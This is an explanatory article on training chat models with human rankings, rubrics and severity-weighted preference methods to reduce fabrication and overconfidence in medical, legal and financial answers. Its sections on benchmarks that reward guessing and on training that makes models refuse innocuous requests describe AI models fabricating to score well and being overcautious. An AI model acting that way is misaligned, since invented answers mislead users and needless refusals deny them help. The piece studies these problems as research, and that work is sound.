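# Ethics tuning: using human rankings to discourage overconfidence and fabrication where AI errors are dangerous

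## What the training is and what it is meant to prevent

Ethics tuning is a little-used name for training a chat model to avoid invented and overconfident answers, especially where a wrong answer could injure someone, lose a court case or cost a lot of money. It extends a common training method in which people compare several answers to the same question and developers train the model to favour the answers those people prefer. Researchers publish most of this work under other headings, such as honesty, factuality, calibration or abstention.

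### From text predictor to chat model

A chat model begins as a pretrained language model, which developers have trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Such a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a pretrained model and a chat model respond to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in an internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built from Llama 3.1, replied in two sentences that Bush was president and served from January 2001 to January 2009.

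Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a pretrained model to follow requests. The classic method comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and turned GPT-3, a pretrained model, into InstructGPT. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

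Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor, called a ranker, followed written instructions to put four to nine model answers in order from best to worst. This order is called a preference ranking, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a number predicting how much rankers would like that answer.

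The last step was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. The chat model generated an answer, the reward model scored it, and the training algorithm adjusted the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The score also included a deduction for moving away from the model from the first step. Without this deduction, a model can drift towards text that scores well only because the reward model was not trained on anything like it.

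Rankings suit this purpose better than example answers do. Lambert explains that training on examples pushes a model to reproduce particular text word by word, while RLHF works on whole answers and also shows the model which kinds of answer to avoid. In ethics tuning, these include answers with fabricated citations.

Ordinary RLHF already reduces fabrication somewhat. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from a supplied text, such as summaries, Ouyang and colleagues found made-up material in 21 per cent of InstructGPT's answers and 41 per cent of GPT-3's. Rankers can check these answers against the text, so the improvement may not carry over to questions where they have nothing to check against. Ouyang and colleagues also listed invented facts, and long hedging answers to simple questions, among InstructGPT's remaining faults.

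The reward model also only approximates human judgments, and people disagree in those judgments. InstructGPT's rankers agreed on about 73 per cent of comparisons. In a test that split the rankers into groups, reward models predicted the choices of rankers in their training groups 72 per cent of the time and those of other rankers 70 per cent.

How much the disagreement matters depends on what role the rankers play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible roles: reproducing the choices the designers would have made, providing evidence about some fact, or having the authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the system should behave. The evidence role fits fabrication best, because whether a court decision exists is a question of fact. If rankers are there to provide evidence, developers should choose them for their expertise, since a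 representative sample of the public has no special authority on questions such as the dose of a heart drug.

### How rankings become rewards

Rankers supply an order, and reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which *Users as Annotators* (2025) sets out in its simplest form:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

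P(A beats B) is the probability that a ranker prefers answer A to answer B for the same prompt, and r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 0.73. A gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten to every reward doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap.

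Developers train the reward model by looking for the rewards that make the observed rankings most probable under the formula. For each pair, the training loss is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred answer 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is much larger.

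*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out that the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that people prefer one answer to another, not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 95 of 100 rankers prefer one answer to a question because its layout is tidier, and 95 of 100 prefer one answer to a second question because the other answer recommends a fatal dose. Both pairs produce a reward gap of about 3. Plain rankings do not record how much harm the worse answer would do, so a developer who wants to penalize dangerous errors more heavily has to add that information.

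### The shorter route

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. For any set of rewards, the model that best balances high reward against staying close to its starting point has a known form: it takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Turned around, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that is identical for all answers to one prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so that term cancels and leaves:

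P(A beats B) = σ(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)])

Here π(A) is the probability the model in training gives answer A, π₀(A) is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets how strongly the training keeps the first probability close to the second. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the chat model directly on ranked pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In tests on models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at summarising and single-turn dialogue.

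They presented DPO as another way to reach the same optimum. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that this holds only if the best model under RLHF would favour the answers that rankers prefer, and that a bad enough starting model breaks this condition. Suppose, for illustration, that the starting model is 30 times as likely to make up a citation as to admit that it has none, rankers favour the admission by a reward gap of 0.3, and β is 0.1. The RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of the admission by e^(0.3/0.1), about 20, so the made-up citation is still 1.5 times as likely as the admission. RLHF is designed to make this compromise between reward and staying close to the starting model. With DPO, according to Yang and colleagues' analysis, the training loss can keep falling while the model still favours the answer that rankers rejected. A strong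 tendency to fabricate can therefore persist after training, even if every ranking favours the admission.

RLHF and DPO are now one stage of training among several, which Lambert places between instruction tuning and a newer stage in which automatic checks supply the reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how such checks work for mathematics and code, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers have turned to rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Another language model applies the criteria to each answer and combines the results into a single score. *JudgmentBench* (2026) calls rankings and rubrics the two dominant forms of feedback where no automatic check exists, and much medical and legal advice cannot be checked automatically.

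### Five terms for getting it wrong, or avoiding it

Take a tenant who asks a chat model how long she has to appeal against an eviction order.

Fabrication is a specific claim that the model invents and presents as fact, such as a citation to a nonexistent court decision, with the parties' names and a year. Overconfidence means stating or implying a higher chance of being right than the model's record supports. For example, a reply might give a deadline of ten days as certain when only seven in ten of the model's "certain" answers are right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If the model attaches 80 per cent confidence to each of a hundred deadlines and 80 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Hedging is answering while marking the answer as uncertain ("probably ten days, but check with the court office"). Abstention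 is declining to answer ("I don't know the deadline where you live").

Error, overconfidence and fabrication do not always occur together. If the model answers ten days with 60 per cent confidence and the true figure is seven, the answer is wrong, but it is not overconfident if 60 per cent of the model's answers at that level are right. The model can also fabricate while hedging. "I believe there was a 1987 appeal on this point, though you should verify it" is an invention if the appeal never took place, and the warning leaves the tenant to search for something that does not exist. A correct answer can also be overconfident, as when the model attaches 99 per cent confidence to a lucky guess.

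Researchers often sum up calibration in one number, the expected calibration error. They sort answers by stated confidence, take the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. With 100 invented answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
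| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points |

The error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 12 percentage points, or 0.12. Overconfidence in the first group and underconfidence in the last both increase it. This model got 68 of 100 answers right, so if it had given all 100 a confidence of 68 per cent, its error would have been zero, but the user would have had no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. The measure also gives a wrong dose the same weight as a wrong film date.

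Abstentions are hard to rank. *Alignment for Honesty* notes that people commonly decide where the line between harmless and harmful answers falls, but the line between what is known and unknown usually depends on the particular model. "I don't know" may be the best available reply from one model and a failure from another that answers the same question correctly nine times in ten. A ranker who sees only the two responses cannot tell which case applies. Ouyang and colleagues met a version of this problem when they tried to measure honesty, which would have meant comparing a model's answer with its own "belief". They could not observe that belief, so they measured whether answers were true instead.

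### What makes a setting high-stakes

A setting is high-stakes when an error could do severe harm, the harm is hard to undo, and the user cannot check the answer. The tenant's question meets all three conditions, because losing a home is severe, a missed deadline may be final, and someone who knew how to look up the rule would probably not have asked. Whether an answer can be checked depends on the user as much as on the topic. A pharmacist who asks about a dose can quickly check the reply in a reference book, but a parent asking at two in the morning may have little except the reply's tone to judge it by. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) warns that overconfidence, especially when a model answers in the role of an expert, may lead people to trust wrong answers.

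The natural response is to penalize errors more heavily where they are dangerous. The error penalty is the amount by which a wrong answer scores below an abstention. Raising it also raises the confidence threshold, which is how likely an answer must be to be right before giving it scores better than abstaining. But a high threshold can lead to omission, the harm done by leaving out something the user needed. For example, a reply might decline to discuss a child's symptoms and so never mention that they call for an ambulance.

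### The name, and two neighbouring subjects

The word "ethics" has some basis here. Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025), in *Desired behaviors*, describe fine-tuning as the point where developers add an "ought" to the statistical patterns of pretraining, for example that a model ought to give truthful responses. They criticize the practice, which in their view hides the question of who gets to choose the values. The name can also mislead, because *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) uses "ethical tuning" for a different practice, adjusting a care robot's character to its surroundings.

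Two other kinds of training are easier to confuse with this one. The first teaches models to take sides in moral dilemmas. *Geometry of Values* (2026) used 12,000 two-option dilemmas to teach small models which of two values to put first, and could then reverse the order by adding or subtracting a set of changes to the model's parameters. A developer may reasonably want either order, but would not want to reverse ethics tuning and get a model that invents court cases.

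Other researchers train models to follow professional codes or, as in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026), study when a professional duty should give way to a general one. Ethics and factual accuracy are harder to separate in this work. In *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics* (2026), Jin, Ying and colleagues drew 1,278 rules from 260 legal, clinical and ethical documents and trained a seven-billion-parameter model over five rounds. The share of risky answers to open-ended questions fell from 16.2 to 3.2 per cent. One of the two tests for risk covered factual errors as well as breaches of law and ethics, and its results stayed unstable from round to round while most other measures improved. Jin and colleagues suspect that this test is close to a test of factual accuracy, which may need other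 methods, such as having the model look things up.

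## Ways of building the penalty into the rankings

Plain rankings lack information about harm. Developers can add it by changing the instructions to rankers, the answers to be compared, the form of the judgement, the choice of judge or the training formula.

One example will serve for all of these. Methotrexate is a drug for rheumatoid arthritis that patients normally take once a week, and taking it every day can kill. A user asks a chat model for the usual starting dose, and the model produces three candidate answers:

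- Plain: "The usual starting dose is 7.5 mg once a week."
- Hedged: "It is probably 7.5 mg once a week, not every day. Check with a pharmacist before taking it."
- Invented: "The usual starting dose is 7.5 mg every day. A 2019 trial of 400 patients confirmed that this is safe."

The trial does not exist.

### Telling rankers what to put first

For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told rankers that truth and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness on most tasks. A less truthful or less harmless answer could rank higher only if it was much more helpful, its fault was slight, and the task "does not seem to be in a 'high stakes domain'". Examples of such domains included medical and legal advice. If two answers were about equally helpful but faulty in different ways, rankers had to give the lower rank to the one more likely to hurt someone.

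Under these rules, the invented answer ranks last, even if it looks useful. The choice between the plain and hedged answers is less clear, since both are true. The instructions discouraged rambling and misplaced doubt. For example, if a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model was supposed to correct the premise, not reply that the matter was unclear. Most rankers would probably put the plain answer first.

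OpenAI did not train InstructGPT on rankings made this way, however. The rankers who labelled its training data put helpfulness above truth and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the opposite order would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work. A model trained to put truth first would sometimes have to refuse requests. The right amount of refusing differs between applications, and the model could start refusing innocuous requests too. OpenAI therefore evaluated InstructGPT by a different rule from the one it used in training.

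Even in training, the rule would have had a limited effect. Rankers also scored each answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for hallucination and harmful advice, but the reward model's loss uses only the order in which they ranked the answers. A written rule can therefore widen the reward gap between the plain and invented answers only by making rankers agree more often. Its effect also depends on what rankers know. A ranker who has never heard of methotrexate may see a precise dose supported by a trial and judge the invented answer the most truthful of the three.

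Developers now publish much broader guidance on how their models should behave. In the first version of its Model Spec, in May 2024, OpenAI ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In later versions, it added that a model should adjust its confidence and hedging where an error could do major harm. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and treats needless caveats as a fault.

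OpenAI's order ranks the plain answer above the hedged one and puts the invented one last, with "I don't know" just above the two kinds of wrong answer. Anthropic's guidance favours the hedged answer if Claude is unsure of the dose and the plain answer if it is sure, but a ranker cannot tell from the text how sure Claude is. Neither approach specifies how much the rewards for these outcomes should differ.

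### Collecting comparisons that contain fabrications

Instructions about fabrication only matter if some of the answers contain it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two ways of finding such answers.

For open questions like the methotrexate one, where the user supplies no source text, OpenAI collected real ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false. It also collected comparisons from human labellers and used them to train its reward models. A pharmacist who saw the invented methotrexate answer could flag it, but a patient who believed it would have no reason to. The collection of flagged answers therefore tends to miss errors that users cannot recognise, and high-stakes errors are often of this kind.

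For tasks in which the prompt includes the relevant text, GPT-4 produced the comparisons itself:

1. GPT-4 answers the prompt.
2. GPT-4 reads the prompt and the answer, and lists everything in the answer that it considers made up. If it finds nothing, there is no pair to build.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the answer without the listed inventions.
4. GPT-4 checks the rewrite. If it finds no inventions, OpenAI keeps the two versions as a pair, with the rewrite as the preferred answer. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

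If the user had pasted in the leaflet from the methotrexate packet, GPT-4 could list "every day" and the 2019 trial as inventions, and the rewrite would be close to the plain answer. Because the rewrite starts from the rejected text, the two versions should differ mainly in the invented material. If the two answers were unrelated, a reward model might instead learn to reward a length or tone that rankers like.

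GPT-4 both writes and checks the answers, so any fabrication it fails to detect stays in the preferred answer. The pairs also don't show whether the plain or the hedged answer is better.

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, replace the self-check with a reference report. Their method is for models that write reports on medical images such as chest X-rays. Software compares the findings in the model's report with those in the reference and sorts the errors into fabricated findings, missing findings, and findings that one report describes as present and the other as absent. GPT-4o then corrects the findings in the model's report but keeps its phrasing. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods, which paired the model's report directly with the reference, mixed clinical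 errors with irrelevant differences of style.

They also search for another patient's image that the faulty report would fit, and reverse the ranking for that image. In the dose example, the equivalent would be a second question about a drug that patients do take every day, so that the model could not succeed just by avoiding the words "every day".

Another set of pairs covers findings that the model got right but was very uncertain about. In these pairs, the rejected report contains an altered version of the finding. This should make the model more confident in correct findings, but it does not teach the model to tell the reader when it is unsure.

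### Judging parts of an answer

A single ranking merges all of an answer's faults into one position. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) separated some of these faults when they trained Sparrow, a DeepMind chat model that could search the web. Raters picked the best of several replies, as usual. In a second task, each participant saw one of the 23 rules Sparrow had to follow, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then recorded whether it did. The researchers used these records to train a rule model, which estimates the probability that a conversation breaks a given rule.

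One of the rules barred Sparrow from offering medical advice or giving an impression of medical expertise. It had to suggest seeing a doctor instead, though it could discuss general questions about medicine. An in-house legal expert helped word this rule and those on legal and financial advice. A usual starting dose could count as either advice or general information. If it is advice, the plain and invented answers both break the rule, whether or not the dose is correct, and the hedged answer comes closest to keeping it.

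Raters judged correctness in a separate set of questions, which asked whether each reply that came with a search result was plausible and whether the evidence supported it. "Every day" is plausible to anyone who does not know the drug, but a rater with an extract from the leaflet can mark it as unsupported. Raters judged 78 per cent of Sparrow's answers with evidence to be both plausible and supported.

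For reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues put the preference score and the average of the rule scores on a comparable scale and added them. Averaging reduces the effect of a single serious breach. Suppose there are 20 rules, and the rule model gives a 0.95 probability that Sparrow has followed each one. If the probability for the medical rule falls to 0.05, the average falls only to 0.905. To choose among finished replies, the researchers instead used the geometric mean, the twentieth root of the product of the 20 probabilities, which falls to 0.82 in this example. Both methods penalize breaking the medical rule no more than breaking the rule against repetition.

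Training made Sparrow better at following most of the rules, but not those on medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggested that this was because Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support its medical answers, and because they had collected less data on these rules. They also suggested that raters may have unknowingly rewarded answers that broke the rules, since many of those who chose between replies had never done the rule task.

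Reinforcement learning also made Sparrow less likely to say "I don't know". On a set of ambiguous questions whose correct answer was "unknown", accuracy fell from 87 to 65 per cent.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had workers mark the faulty words themselves. The workers read each answer alongside passages containing the relevant facts. They marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, marked claims that were wrong or that the passages did not support, and noted missing information. The researchers trained one reward model for each kind of fault and combined them:

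reward = Σₖ wₖ Σⱼ Rₖ(j) − deduction for moving away from the starting model

Here k is the kind of fault, j is a segment of the answer, Rₖ(j) is the score reward model k gives that segment, and wₖ is the weight of that kind of fault. The fact model scores each sentence +1 if it finds no error and −1 if it finds one, and its weight was 0.5. Each score comes at the end of its sentence, so the training algorithm can match the score to the sentence.

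On factual accuracy alone, the plain answer scores 0.5, the hedged answer 1.0 and the invented answer −1.0. The hedged answer scores higher than the plain one only because it has two error-free sentences instead of one. The relevance model might narrow that lead if it rated the advice about a pharmacist as irrelevant.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on T5-large, a small language model, with questions that needed paragraph-length answers. Their fact model found no error in 81.6 per cent of sentences after this training, 78.1 per cent after training on ordinary rankings and 74.9 per cent before either kind of training. The comparison favours their method because T5-large was trained against the same fact model, but human judges also found fewer factual errors. Marking faults took about as long as ranking, roughly six minutes per question.

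Choosing the weights involves trade-offs. When the researchers raised the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4, answers became shorter and the share of sentences without factual errors fell to 76 per cent. When they removed the reward for completeness, answers were concise and accurate but left out relevant information. Penalizing only false statements is likely to cause similar omissions.

The method depends on having trustworthy passages. It also applies the same 0.5 penalty to every false sentence, whether the sentence gives a fatal dosing schedule or misstates the number of patients in a trial.

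### Specialists as rankers and as writers of rubrics

The rankers in this early work were mostly not specialists. Ouyang and colleagues screened theirs on how well they spotted offensive or sensitive text, agreed with the researchers' own rankings, and answered delicate prompts. Glaese and colleagues recruited British native English speakers with at least an undergraduate degree, and noted that raters often lacked the knowledge to tell whether the evidence supported a statement.

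A developer can give the same ranking task to pharmacists. They would put the invented answer last because they know the drug, while other rankers might be impressed by the trial. But their ranking still wouldn't show how much worse the invented answer is than the others. Specialists are also expensive, and a reward model may need tens of thousands of comparisons.

Rubrics make a specialist's time go further, because the specialist writes the criteria for a question only once. Each criterion carries points, and an answer's total, usually divided by the highest possible score, becomes its reward:

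reward = Σᵢ pᵢmᵢ / (sum of the positive pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Physicians wrote criteria of this kind, some with negative points, for HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of answers about health. For the methotrexate question, a pharmacist might write the following:

| Criterion | Points | Plain | Hedged | Invented |
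|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives once-weekly dosing | +5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gives 7.5 mg as the starting amount | +3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Warns against daily use | +2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Recommends daily use | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Cites a study that does not exist | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Reward (total divided by 10) | | 0.8 | 1.0 | −1.1 |

The pharmacist has now recorded how bad the error is. A bare "I don't know" would score 0, so the error penalty for the invented answer is 1.1. If the developer sets all negative totals to zero, perhaps because the training program expects rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty disappears and the fatal answer scores the same as "I don't know."

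The rubric also ranks the hedged answer above the plain one, the reverse of OpenAI's published order. This is because the pharmacist chose to give points for a warning, and another pharmacist might have deducted a point for "probably". A language model can fairly easily apply criteria about facts in the answer, but the last criterion is harder because the grader has to find out whether the trial exists.

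### Weighting pairs by severity

Severity can also enter through the training formula. In DPO, let G be the reward gap that the model has learned so far between preferred answer A and rejected answer B, which is the quantity inside σ in the DPO formula. The ordinary loss for the pair is −log σ(G). A developer can multiply the loss by a weight w, or subtract an offset Δ from the gap:

weighted loss = −w log σ(G)

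offset loss = −log σ(G − Δ)

A weight makes each correction larger. An offset requires a wider gap before the corrections start to fade. The size of the correction is w(1 − σ(G)) with a weight and 1 − σ(G − Δ) with an offset, which gives these values:

| Gap learned so far | Ordinary DPO | Weight of 3 | Offset of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.05 |

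For the pair of plain and invented answers, a weight makes the training updates larger at the start, while an offset keeps the updates going long after they would have almost stopped under ordinary DPO. For the pair of plain and hedged answers, a developer could set the offset near zero, since the choice between them matters little.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* sets Δ from the scores of the two answers:

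Δ = α f(score(A) − score(B))

The function f increases with the difference in scores, and α sets how much the offset counts. If α is zero, the method reduces to ordinary DPO. The scores can come from an automatic measure or from people, and a developer can also ask rankers how much better one answer is. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* relates the method to an older technique that penalizes serious errors more heavily. Its experiments covered writing positive film reviews, reducing toxic language and summarizing text. To use the method to discourage dangerous advice, a developer would have to supply scores that measure danger.

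*ClinCoT* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the offset to models that answer questions about medical images. Two medical language models grade each answer from 0 to 1. The researchers average the two scores and multiply the result by e^(−d), where d is the difference between the two scores, which lowers the score of a disputed answer. But if the graders disagree about the rejected answer, its lower score increases the offset, so the model being trained has to separate the pair more widely even though the evidence is weaker.

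Compared with ordinary DPO, the offset itself raised accuracy on yes-or-no and other closed questions from 71.4 to 73.4 per cent in one standard test set and from 62.6 to 65.9 per cent in another.

*MMedPO* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2024) also deals with medical images, and it gives each pair of answers a weight, w. In some pairs, the rejected answer contains plausible medical errors, which either the model in training makes or GPT-4o adds. Several medical language models then score how clinically relevant the rejected answer is, passing the score from one to the next until they agree or run out of rounds. The rescaled score is w. In other pairs, the researchers blur the diseased part of the image, and the weight depends on how confidently a visual tool located that part.

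Clinical relevance differs from severity. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a rejected answer that places a gallstone in the lung, which they consider too absurd to teach the model much. The invented methotrexate answer would probably get a high weight because it reads like something a doctor might write. An answer recommending a daily dose of a harmless vitamin might get a similar weight. The plain and hedged answers would not form a pair, because the rejected answer in a pair always contains an error.

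Zhu and colleagues report that their method beat earlier ones by an average of 14.2 per cent on questions about images and 51.7 per cent on written reports. They scored the reports on how closely the wording matched a reference, which does not show whether dangerous errors fell more than trivial ones. Clinicians did not rate how much harm each error would do in either of these medical projects, although the formulas could include such ratings.

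### Setting a limit on harm

Weights and offsets still put everything on one scale, whereas *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harm separately. The workers first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A worker could therefore record that one answer was both more helpful and more harmful than the other.

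The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together trained a cost model, C:

loss = −log σ(C(H) − C(L)) − log σ(s_H C(H)) − log σ(s_L C(L))

H is the more harmful answer, L is the less harmful one, and s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term trains the model to put the answers in the right order, as in any reward model. The other two fix the zero point, so that unsafe answers tend to get positive costs and safe answers negative ones. An ordinary reward model has no fixed zero point, because only differences between rewards matter, so a developer could not use it to set a limit.

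The chat model then trains towards the highest average reward that keeps average cost within the limit:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

E means the average over the model's answers, and d makes the limit stricter or looser. To solve this, Dai and colleagues in effect reward each answer with R − λC and adjust λ as they go. If the average cost is over the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. If it is under the limit, λ falls. With invented scores for the three methotrexate answers, the effect looks like this:

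| Answer | R | C | Reward if λ = 0 | If λ = 0.5 | If λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Hedged | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Invented | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −5.5 |

With no penalty, the invented answer ranks first because it seems the most helpful. A moderate penalty puts the plain answer first, and a large one favours the hedged answer. So a stronger penalty on harm can make a model more cautious even when it already has the right answer.

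This depends on whether the cost model scores a wrong dose as harmful. Dai and colleagues illustrate the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness with a user who asks how to become a serial killer, and the safe response to that request is to refuse. The methotrexate question is innocent, so the harm comes from a factual error in the answer, and a crowdworker could easily label that answer as safe.

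The limit also applies only to the average cost. Dai and colleagues first aimed to keep the cost of every answer below zero, but settled for the average because reinforcement learning could not readily guarantee more. If 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, so the model meets the limit when d is zero.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that replace this limit. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee to hold with high probability. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, which should make it harder for many harmless answers to offset a few very dangerous ones.

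## What theory says about penalties and rankings

Whether a developer uses weights, offsets or rubric points, someone has to decide how large the penalty for an error should be. Theory can help, starting with why models make false statements at all. In the best-known answer, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that pretraining produces some false statements even if every training text is true, and that these survive later training because developers judge models by tests that reward guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature*, added an experiment and a fuller proposal for changing the tests.

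### Errors from pretraining

By "hallucination" Kalai and colleagues mean a plausible false statement, so the word covers ordinary errors as well as fabrications. Their proof compares writing statements with a simpler task, sorting them into true and false. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the kind of text the model trained on and half false ones picked at random. Sort them by the model's own probabilities: a statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Then:

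rate of false statements in the model's writing ≥ 2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of possible true statements. δ measures miscalibration, as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the share of true text that those statements make up.

Both kinds of sorting mistake lead to false statements. If a false statement is sorted as true, the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. That is at least twice its share of the pile, which explains the 2 in the formula. If a true statement is sorted as false, the model rarely generates it. But a calibrated model must give statements below the cut-off the same total probability as they have in true text. The true ones can account for only a little of that probability, so most of the rest goes to false ones.

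If someone's birthday is missing from the training data, a model has no pattern to distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues showed that, for facts like this, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The number of facts that appear once helps estimate how many never appear, much as a naturalist who keeps finding species only once can expect to have missed many others.

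If 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This figure omits correction terms that shrink as the training data grow. With those terms included, the guaranteed minimum for a perfectly calibrated model is about 8 per cent with a million training examples and about 18 per cent with 100 million.

The result explains invented birthdays better than invented citations. Models are notorious for inventing references, yet few references should appear only once in the training data, because web pages, CVs and other publications mention most published work several times. In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their general inequality allows for this cause, but the share of facts that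 appear only once does not predict how many such errors to expect. Fabricated court decisions may come from both rare facts and a poor model, because lawyers cite a few leading cases constantly and most others hardly ever.

The proof also depends on calibration. Pretraining encourages calibration but later training can disturb it, so the proof does not show that a chat model must make false statements. As a counterexample, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know".

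### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this scoring, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". For example, guessing a random date for someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repair) and Humanity's Last Exam (questions written by experts). In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not meaningfully help the user scores 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some faults, such as hallucinations, scores 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score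 lower than a fabricated answer.

The 2026 version shows the effect on two OpenAI models from 2025. Both answered the 4,326 short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA. The last two columns subtract 0 or 1 point for each wrong answer, per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score without penalty | Score with penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |
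| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it made almost four times as many errors. Deducting more than about 0.08 of a point per error would reverse the ranking.

Scoring only for accuracy can also discourage developers from adopting a remedy. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple one, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71 to 61 per cent, but it raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error carried a penalty of 1.

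Kalai and colleagues trace the idea of penalizing errors in tests to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. They propose stating the penalty in the questions of tests that developers already use, because few people pay attention to specialist tests of hallucination. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they do. When the rules were stated and the check was adapted to pick the better answer if errors carried no penalty, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher with the check than without it, both with no penalty and with a penalty of 1.

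### Objections

The argument about tests assumes that scores influence how developers build models. Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimize for scores when they choose data, designs and algorithms. That is plausible, but they do not measure how much fabrication this causes.

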